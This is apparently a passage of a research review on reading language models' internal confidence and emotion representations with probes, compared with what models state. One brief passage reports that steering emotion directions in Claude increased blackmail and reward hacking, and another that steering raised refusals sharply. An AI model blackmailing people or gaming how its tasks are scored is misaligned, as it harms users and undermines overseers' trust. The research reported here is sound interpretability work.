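Researchers can check all three against outcomes by measuring calibration and discrimination. A signal is well calibrated (has a low calibration error) if, for example, answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. It discriminates well (has a high AUROC) if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

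The three measures differ in how much calibration they need. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that probes need no separate calibration step because their training labels are already outcomes. Answer probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers correct them with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For example, if the logits of two options differ by 8, the option with the higher logit has a raw probability of 0.9997, and dividing the logits by 4.1 lowers that to 0.88.

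*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines faithful calibration as the match between a model's stated and internal confidence, which can't be judged from whether its answers are correct. It scores a response as 1 minus the average gap between how decisive each sentence sounds and how confident the model is in it. A sentence that sounds 90% sure when the internal confidence is 40% scores 0.5, which is also the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) used a dataset-level version of this score and found that models got about 0.5 or less without special instructions, and that asking them to express uncertainty added at most 0.2. Any such score can only be as good as its estimate of the model's internal confidence.

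### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use confidence when they decide whether to answer. They put 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They took the answer probability from this first round, temperature-scaled it and called the result calibrated confidence. In a separate pass, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

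They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set. Calibrated confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors tested. In a further round, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o responded to the threshold but was much more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

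To test for a causal effect, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 high-confidence trials and over 25 low-confidence trials, then added the difference between the averages to the model's activations or subtracted it. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options. That figure is not very informative, because Gemma always gave its most probable option, so shifting probability away from abstaining is almost the same as abstaining less. They had also selected the trials by the gap between the probability of abstaining and that of the real options, so the difference they added may encode willingness to answer as well as confidence.

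Stated confidence correlated only modestly with calibrated confidence (about 0.3 to 0.4) and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, each measure helped predict abstention after accounting for the other.

Kumaran and colleagues then looked for a common source in Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer. Linear probes predicted stated confidence with an R² of 0.39 and calibrated confidence with an R² of 0.58. Adding the activations to calibrated confidence raised the R² for stated confidence by 0.27, and adding them to stated confidence raised the R² for calibrated confidence by 0.45. But adding either measure to the activations raised the R² for the other by less than 0.003. At the last token of the question, before Gemma had read the options, the probes predicted almost nothing.

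So the activations contain everything the two measures share, and much about each that the other lacks. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe both measures as partial readouts of a richer internal state, which may have several dimensions. They propose one component tied to producing the answer and another tied to evaluating it. The probes left 61% of the variance in stated confidence unexplained. Some of that variance may arise later, since *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that stated confidence was much easier to decode just after Gemma's answer than just before it.

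These results don't show that Gemma's activations held hidden knowledge of which answers were right. A probe for correctness on the same activations reached an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. If the activations had held such knowledge in a linearly readable form, the probe should have outperformed the output. The correctness signal that remained after accounting for both confidence measures predicted abstention only at chance (0.51). Gemma's decisions followed its confidence, even when that confidence was misplaced.

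Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, warn more sharply against treating a readable signal as knowledge of the outcome. They inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems for four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of which they also tested in a reasoning mode. Linear probes detected the corrupted context with an AUROC above 0.98, but among the corrupted problems, the same probes were near chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

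### What a clustered report loses

A stated confidence can vary only as much as the values the model uses. If a report takes each value i with probability p_i, the information it can carry is at most its entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Suppose 90% of answers state the same value and the other 10% spread evenly over ten other values, so that each has a probability of 0.01. Then

H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 10 × 0.01 × 6.644 ≈ 0.8 bits.

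An internal signal with 16 equally likely levels carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so at least 3.2 bits don't reach the reader. How much this matters depends on what the lost bits were about. Recording whether an answer is right takes at most one bit, so a report with only two values could in principle indicate correctness perfectly.

Models' stated confidence really does cluster about this much. As mentioned at the start, small instruction-tuned models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 answers were 90 or higher. When Goel and colleagues required a structured confidence score, their models gave only two values, and answers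 with the high value were wrong about as often as those with the low one.

In Ferdous (2026), *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 image conditions, even in severe low light, where its accuracy was 22%, compared with 99% on clean images. The title overstates the evidence that the model knows when it is wrong. On clean images, token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 for detecting errors and stated confidence had 0.49, but the model made only one error in 100 images. In severe low light, where it made many errors, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.62, with a confidence interval that included chance.

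### Probes against stated confidence

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gaps in calibration in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They fitted a logistic probe to activations at the last token before the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. They tested it on new TriviaQA questions and three other factual datasets. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

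| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 10,000 labelled questions. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA labels to recalibrate the model's stated confidence, its calibration error on TriviaQA fell to 0.013, as low as the probe's. On the other three datasets, the recalibrated confidence still had an average error of 0.274, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. Recalibration therefore worked only for the kind of question used to fit it.

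The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. On SimpleQA, the source of Kumaran and colleagues' questions, the probe's overall AUROC for Ministral was 0.628, close to their result for Gemma.

In other models, the two signals rank answers equally well. For an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.756 for a probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but a calibration error of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. On these questions, the stated numbers appear to be rescaled, with the order of the forecasts preserved but the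 spacing between them wrong.

Kale (2026) compared confidence before and after answering in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*. In five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the best probes had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence, depending on the domain and timing. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kale could measure only stated confidence. On mathematics, the average AUROC of stated confidence in these two models rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards, but only from 0.59 to 0.62 in the open models. The clustering in small models may therefore be a poor guide to larger ones.

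A probe also needs to predict better than a classifier that uses only the text of the question. Ghosh and colleagues fitted probes to the model's internal states from before it answered, to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. They counted a probe as informative from the first layer where its AUROC was at least 0.65 both there and at the next depth. At that layer, the probe failed to beat a classifier based on word counts in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions. Probes at their best layers beat the classifier by 0.04 to 0.13, but Ghosh and colleagues had excluded any test in which the probe didn't beat it at any layer.

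They also show how calibration error can mislead. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error measures miscalibration, and resolution measures how well the signal separates likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The table compares three signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The stated confidence is one of five phrases, which Ghosh and colleagues converted to calibrated probabilities.

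| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated phrase | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated phrase has the lowest calibration error, but it is the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its values stay close to the average success rate, like the forecasts of someone who predicts a 28% chance of rain every day.

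### Whether differently worded questions measure the same thing

If stated confidence measures one internal quantity, different ways of asking for it should rank the answers similarly. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by eliciting confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as a choice of five phrases, and as a decision to answer or pass, where a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. They had preregistered a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, and all three pairs fell below it. The number correlated with the phrase at 0.13 and with the decision at −0.07, and the phrase correlated with the decision at 0.25.

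Clustering explains part of this, because a signal that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything, but it doesn't explain the contradictions. Under the scoring rule, answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above two thirds, and at 90% confidence the expected gain is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. At least one of the two responses was therefore not based on a stable estimate of being right. The result of comparing a probe with these models' stated confidence depends heavily on how the researcher asks for that confidence.

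### The claim that the two signals are orthogonal

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, propose a geometric explanation for the gap. They fitted one ridge probe to how often Qwen2.5-7B answered each question correctly and another to the confidence it stated. The test R² reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence, and the cosine between the two weight vectors stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model encodes its chance of being right and its stated confidence in nearly orthogonal directions, and that it fails to use the first direction when generating text.

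A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this, because directions at right angles can still give readings that move together. If the two entries of an activation are always equal, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 but identical readings. Noise in the weights also pushes cosines towards zero. If two probes both put a weight of 0.5 on the same real component, and each also puts a weight of 11 on a different unused component, as in the earlier example of an unpenalised probe, their cosine is 0.25 / 121.25 ≈ 0.002 even though they read the same quantity. Ridge regression reduces this problem, but Miao and Ungar chose the penalty that predicted best, which may not give the least noisy direction.

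Their second method gives a different result. They subtracted average activations on low-confidence cases from those on high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine between the two differences rose to 0.26. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Noise would not produce a strongly negative value. However, if the model stated higher confidence on the questions it got wrong, that alone would make the two differences point in opposite directions. The relation between the two signals evidently depends on the prompt and the method, so "orthogonal" is a better description of one pair of probes than of the model.

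Adding the direction for stated confidence raised Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Miao and Ungar use this effect to correct the model's stated confidence. They estimate the model's accuracy on a question with a probe, then steer the stated confidence to match. They report that this improves calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. The user sees a better number only because an external procedure has copied the probe's estimate into the model's output.

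### Training a model to state a probe's estimate

Xi and colleagues train the model so that nobody needs access to its activations afterwards:

1. Sample 20 responses to each training question, each with reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence.
2. Score each response with the probe.
3. Replace every confidence number in the response with the probe's score.
4. Use another language model to filter out responses whose wording doesn't fit the new number.
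5. Fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one variant, every response to a question gets the average probe score for that question. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns are averages over the three datasets not used in training.

| Method | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
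|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuning without new numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Trained on the share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on average probe scores | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The new numbers caused almost all of the improvement. Probe scores worked better than the share of right answers, which is surprising because that share more accurately estimated how well the model did on each training question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's ranking reflects what the model's activations encode, so the trained model can reproduce it on new questions, while some of the variation in the share of right answers has to be memorised. To test this, they kept the probe's ranking but replaced its values with those from the share of right answers. The error on the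 other datasets was 0.145, most of the way from 0.227 to 0.113.

The trained model also learns to miss the errors that the probe misses. In multiple-choice tests, the probe's confidence still averaged 0.67 when the original model chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options. Every other source of confidence also stayed high.

Training a model to state its confidence can also fail outright. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli preregistered an attempt on Gemma 3 4B. The training targets came from the share of ten sampled answers that were correct, not from a probe. As planned, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers, but this left almost no examples of low confidence. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, and the preregistered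 rule required stopping.

Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 when the targets were shuffled among questions. The 0.774 was higher than the 0.701 from the entropy of the first output token, but lower than the 0.837 from the best probe on the original model. The trained model stated only 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, so it had learned to sort answers into two groups, but its confidence was still about 18 points too extreme in both. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points here as well.

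### A repaired report or a new one

Training might improve how the model converts an existing internal signal into a stated confidence. It might also teach the model a new way to predict its accuracy, for example from the wording of the question. Better calibration is consistent with both explanations, as was the improvement in number comparison after fine-tuning.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that training can repair stated confidence. In Llama-3-8B, calibration training cut the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 52 points to under 5. The study describes this result as consistent with a "geometry-preserving readout", in which training mainly changes how late layers turn an existing uncertainty signal into a number. Xi and colleagues' finding that probe scores are easier to learn than more accurate labels also supports this interpretation.

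Other results are at least as consistent with training having created a new report. Xi and colleagues trained separate models on probe scores, on agreement among answers and on the original stated numbers, and each ended up closest to its own target. The model evidently learns whatever number it is taught, including an overconfident one. They also fine-tuned the base version of the model, while the probe had read the reasoning version, so the better reports come from a different network than the bad ones. A trained number can even disagree with the rest of the response. After training with ConfTuner, a method that adjusts only the final confidence, 28.0% of the responses that also mentioned a confidence in their reasoning gave a final number more than 20 points away from it, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

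Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the trained model's activations along the direction that carries the internal signal. They would keep the question and answer fixed and check whether the stated confidence changes by the amount the probe predicts. If it didn't change, the model would probably be estimating its accuracy in some other way, and its stated confidence could be wrong on unfamiliar questions even while the internal signal remained accurate.

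## Reading the kind and intensity of emotion representations

Researchers compare emotion readings with the labels people give to texts, with people's ratings of emotion words, and with changes in the model's output. They rely on these comparisons because there is no independent record of how strongly a model represents an emotion such as anger. For a confidence reading, they can check how often the model's answers are right.

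Psychologists often describe emotions along two dimensions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Grief and fear are both unpleasant, but fear is usually higher in arousal. Intensity is how strong a particular emotion is, and it differs from both dimensions. Grief, for example, can be intense but low in arousal.

Studies of this kind measure how models represent emotion concepts but do not establish that a model feels anything. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) states that its emotion vectors are directions associated with labelled emotional content, not subjective experience.

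### Building an emotion direction

The most influential recipe comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). As Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes it, the recipe has four steps:

1. Have a model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, without using the word for it or a direct synonym. Claude wrote stories for 171 emotions on 100 topics.
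2. Average the activations over each emotion's stories.
3. Subtract the average over the other emotions' stories.
4. Find the principal components that explain half the variance among activations on neutral dialogues, and remove them from the result.

The reading for a new activation is its component along the resulting direction. The stories are labeled with the kind of emotion but not its intensity, so the method doesn't guarantee that a larger reading means a more intense emotion.

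The average subtracted also affects what the direction measures. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents unpleasantness and the second represents what distinguishes fear from sadness. If the averages are (4, 1) for fear, (4, −1) for sadness and (0, 0) for neutral text, then fear minus neutral is (4, 1), which mostly measures unpleasantness. Fear minus sadness is (0, 2), which measures only what distinguishes the two emotions.

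Whether "pain" looks distinct from "fear" depends heavily on the baseline. Barenholtz gives an example from Tagliabue and colleagues' work on pain in 25 open models. The cosine between the pain and fear directions was 0.12 when they built the pain direction by subtracting controls that included fear, and 0.58 when they built both directions against a common neutral baseline.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

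Sofroniew and colleagues found that similar emotions had similar directions, and that the two main axes of variation among the directions roughly matched valence and arousal. Adding emotion directions to Claude's activations changed its preferences. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding them also increased the rates of blackmail and of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

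These effects are evidence that the directions influence behaviour, but they don't calibrate the readings. In the birth-year experiment, researchers knew which decade Llama-2-7B should name after a swap. Nobody knows how much more often a model should resort to blackmail when an emotion representation doubles in strength, so researchers have no true relation to compare it with when testing whether the direction is intervention-faithful.

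The directions also represent the emotions of characters other than the assistant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that Claude has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those from third-person stories. A high fear reading may therefore reflect the fear of a fictional character, of the user whose message the model is processing, or of the assistant whose reply it is writing. Interpreting the reading as the model's own state requires first ruling out the other characters in the text as its source.

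### Valence and arousal in open models

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether these results extend beyond Claude by applying a similar method to two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers then ran both models on both sets of stories. At each layer, they correlated the first principal component of the emotion directions with human ratings of valence, and the second with human ratings of arousal.

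The table shows the highest correlation at any layer. Claude's figures are included for comparison and come from a single layer in the later part of the model.

| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
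| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Valence replicated well with either set of stories. For arousal, which model wrote the stories mattered more than which model read them. Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both models, which rules out the explanation that each model reads its own writing best. The paper suggests that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of excitement, but does not test this.

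A model can hold information about arousal even when its second principal component tracks arousal only weakly. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built directions for 27 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from labelled Reddit comments, subtracting the average for neutral comments. No single principal component correlated with arousal above 0.54, but a weighted combination of several reached 0.87. They fitted the combination to the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words, though human ratings worked at least as well.

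As with the birth-year probe, part of the 0.87 may be due to chance. Ten components unrelated to arousal would typically reach a correlation of about 0.62 on 27 values if fitted without a penalty, though Sun and colleagues did use one.

Sun and colleagues also tested the axes on human ratings of 44,728 individual words. At the best layers, the readings correlated with the ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so they accounted for about half of the variance in the valence ratings but only 5% in the arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on a situation, which an isolated word doesn't provide. The 0.71 is not directly comparable with the 0.72 to 0.83 in the table, because van der Ben and colleagues averaged over whole stories, which removes much of the noise.

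The best layer also varied between models. In Apertus-8B, the correlation with valence was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked early, and on Apertus's stories it fell close to zero by layer 18. The overall pattern of similarities among Gemma's emotion directions stayed fairly stable as the correlation fell, so the valence information may still have been present but no longer the main axis of variation. A probe fitted to valence could have tested this.

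### Comparing a map of emotions with human ratings

Another approach compares the whole arrangement of emotions with human ratings, much as similarity analysis does for numbers. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to use the model's activations to tell the two apart, and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. They placed the emotions on a flat map that preserved these distances as well as possible.

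Such a map has no fixed orientation or scale, so Choi and Weber rotated and resized it to fit the human ratings. If x_i is an emotion's position on the map and y_i is its human valence and arousal, both measured from their averages, they chose the rotation R and scale s that minimise

Σ_i ‖y_i − s·R·x_i‖²

The fitted map had a significantly higher R² than 2,000 fits to shuffled emotion labels at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and, in a later test, 34 of 80 in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. If no layer had any real alignment, about one in twenty would reach significance by chance.

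Choi and Weber built the map without using human ratings, so its agreement with those ratings doesn't come from how it was built. But a map that captured only valence could also do better than shuffled labels, so passing this test is not evidence that a model represents arousal.

Sun and colleagues found that the emotions they studied formed a rough circle in the plane of the two fitted axes, as in Russell's 1980 model of human emotion. They measured circularity as the average distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances, and got 4.08 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83, so only Llama's score clearly suggests a ring.

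The circle is also partly a product of the method. The regression chose the axes along which the 27 directions best matched the ratings, so a good fit will reproduce whatever shape the ratings have. Sun and colleagues note that the method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle, because the ratings are of words while the directions come from text passages. They also say that a circle alone doesn't show that the axes correspond to human concepts of valence and arousal or influence behaviour.

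Choi and Weber's maps instead formed a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Choi and Weber relate this shape to more recent psychological work, in which arousal tends to rise as emotions become more pleasant or more unpleasant.

Neither shape shows how a model represents intensity. The maps plot each emotion as a single point, so they don't show where mild irritation lies in relation to rage.

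### Steering and removing emotion directions

Sun and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the valence (pleasantness) and arousal (excitement) axes while it answered neutral prompts, and a separate model rated the answers on each from 1 to 5. At full strength, steering towards pleasantness raised valence by 0.75, and steering towards unpleasantness lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards excitement raised arousal by 0.50 with little change in valence. But steering towards pleasantness also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much. They attribute this to people's known tendency to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant wording as more arousing.

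Steering the model toward lower arousal made it refuse more requests, raising its refusal rate from 20% to 86% on one benchmark. One proposed explanation is that steering directly changes the probability of particular words, such as "sorry" and "can't" in refusals. If so, steering may change behaviour through word choice rather than through anything like an emotion guiding a decision.

Khan and colleagues measured how well emotion directions predict sentiment and how much accuracy models lose when those directions are removed. They built directions for eight emotions in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A probe that used only the readings along these eight directions told positive tweets from negative ones with 89% accuracy in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. Removing the directions lowered the models' own accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random removals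 of the same size did. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The directions therefore carry a lot of information about sentiment, but removing them has little effect on the models, which may have the same information in other directions. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

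### How much the vocabulary explains

A story about grief contains words such as "funeral" even if it never names the emotion. Barenholtz tested how well such vocabulary alone indicates the emotion by averaging the static vectors of a story's words. A word's static vector depends only on which other words it tends to appear with, so the average ignores word order and context. The average serves as a baseline, like the floor for a probe.

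Anthropic did not release its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for an independent replication. On new topics, directions built from averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They gave the correct emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for guessing. Directions built from only the word for each emotion gave the correct one for 28% to 33%.

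Forbidding the emotion word therefore leaves other emotional vocabulary in the stories, so decoding their emotion is weak evidence that a model has computed anything beyond word associations. The test does not show how much Claude's activations would add on the same stories. For pain, the language models outperformed the word vectors. Directions in all 25 models separated pain from intense positive experiences, while the word vectors reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71.

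This objection also applies to agreement with human ratings. Barenholtz cites work by Hollis and colleagues that recovered people's valence and arousal ratings from static vectors.

### What a larger reading could mean

A larger anger reading could mean that the text expresses stronger anger, that the text is more clearly about anger, or that more of the text is emotional. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that the average reading over a text is the product of three things: the strength of the anger, how certain the model is that it is anger, and the share of the text that expresses it. Three different texts could then give the same reading:

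| Text | Strength | Certainty | Share of text | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild irritation throughout | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong emotion that could be anger or fear | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Clear rage in half of the sentences | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Choi and Weber's results show that an activation's distance from the boundary between two emotions could reflect the model's certainty. When a model named the wrong emotion, its activation usually lay closer to the boundary between the right emotion and the one it named. Distances from these boundaries predicted whether the model's classification was correct, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.87 for Mistral-7B. A large distance therefore partly indicates a clear case, but intense emotions may also be easier to classify, so this result doesn't separate certainty from intensity.

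To separate the three, a researcher could write several versions of each scenario and vary one factor at a time:

- Intensity, from mild irritation to rage, checked against people's ratings of how strongly the character feels.
- Certainty, checked by the share of readers who choose "anger" from a list of emotions.
- Amount, the number of emotional sentences in a text of fixed length, checked with averaged word vectors.

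With every combination of high and low values, a regression could estimate the effect of each factor:

reading = a + b₁ · intensity + b₂ · certainty + b₃ · amount

A good measure of intensity would have a large b₁ and values of b₂ and b₃ close to zero. If the factors multiply, as in the illustration, the effect of intensity would change with the other two, so the regression should include interactions among the factors. The researcher would need more than two levels of intensity to learn whether the readings preserve the spacing between levels or only their order. Giving the emotion to different characters would test whose emotion the direction tracks.

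Van der Ben et al., Sun et al., Choi and Weber, and Khan et al. did not vary the three factors separately. Anthropic's graded scenarios come closer to doing so. Barenholtz describes them as changing one quantity while keeping the wording nearly constant, so vocabulary can explain little of any change in the reading.

Such scenarios can still confound an emotion's intensity with certainty about which emotion it is. If a parent has waited ten hours instead of ten minutes for news of a missing child, the fear is probably stronger, but it is also clearer that the emotion is fear. Having the parent say "I'm afraid" in both versions would make the emotion about equally clear, so any remaining difference in the readings would be better evidence of intensity. Even then, the intensity would be that of the parent's fear as the text describes it.

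## Checking a model's ratings and reports of its own state

There is no right answer to check an emotion reading against, so an obvious alternative is to ask the model about its state. AI developers already do this in welfare assessments, which examine whether a model might have states that matter morally. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites two such assessments by Anthropic, published in the system cards (reports on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.7 and for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In both, Anthropic asked models to rate their own sentiment on a numeric scale. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also compared the ratings with readings from emotion probes and found at most moderate correlations.

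Anthropic read those probes after asking for the rating. But a welfare assessment is meant to determine the model's state during ordinary use, when nobody is asking for a rating. Martorell and Bianchi therefore compared ratings with probe readings taken before and after the question.

### Ratings and probes over a conversation

The study covered eight instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty topics were everyday, such as growing herbs on a balcony, and 40 were meant to bring out a particular state.

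The four states were wellbeing (happy or sad), interest (interested or bored), focus (focused or distracted) and impulsivity (impulsive or planning). To build each probe, they had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite system prompts, such as telling it to be happy or sad. They subtracted the average activations under one prompt from those under the other and divided each entry of the difference by its variance. Without that division, the massive activations in Gemma 3 would have dominated the direction.

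After every response, they asked the model a question such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They then discarded the question and the answer, so later turns contained no ratings. The score was the average digit, weighted by the model's probability for each:

rating = Σ d · P(d), for d from 0 to 9

Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, recovers some of the information lost when the model's written ratings cluster on a few digits. If a model gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the weighted average is 5.3, although the model would usually write 5. The most probable digit had an entropy of 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the state, while the weighted average had 0.85 to 1.54 bits.

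From turn 1 to turn 10 of the conversation, the ratings and the probe readings moved in opposite directions for three of the four states. The average rating rose for all four, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. The probe readings fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations for wellbeing, interest and focus, and rose only for impulsivity.

The two could still be related within a turn, so Martorell and Bianchi removed the drift with a regression:

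rating = a + b · log(turn) + β · reading + (conversation and topic effects) + error

β is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, when the reading rises by one standard deviation. The table gives the average β over the eight models for readings at four places. The last column comes from the original conversation, in which the user's real next message replaces the rating question.

| State | Whole response before the question | First token of that response | First token of the rating | First token of the next ordinary reply |
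|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Eight models and four states gave 32 combinations. The probe's readings were positively and significantly associated with the ratings in 13 of them before the question and in 19 after it, at the moment of answering. In those combinations, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. Selecting significant cases inflates both averages, which are 1.0% and 8.4% over all 32 combinations.

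### Why ratings follow the later reading

Poor probes could explain the weak association before the question. Martorell and Bianchi checked the probes by steering each model both ways along every direction and asking another model to judge which of the two responses sounded happier, more interested, and so on. The judge chose correctly 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. They also told the models to respond in, for example, the happiest or the saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and read the probes on the new responses. The readings differed in the right direction in all 32 combinations, significantly in 31.

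So the probes do track the tone of a response. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may not measure any state beyond that tone, but argue that a rating is a poor measure of a model's state if it doesn't even track the tone of the model's last response.

A reading from the first token of the response is about as weakly associated with the rating as the average over the whole response, so averaging is not the explanation either.

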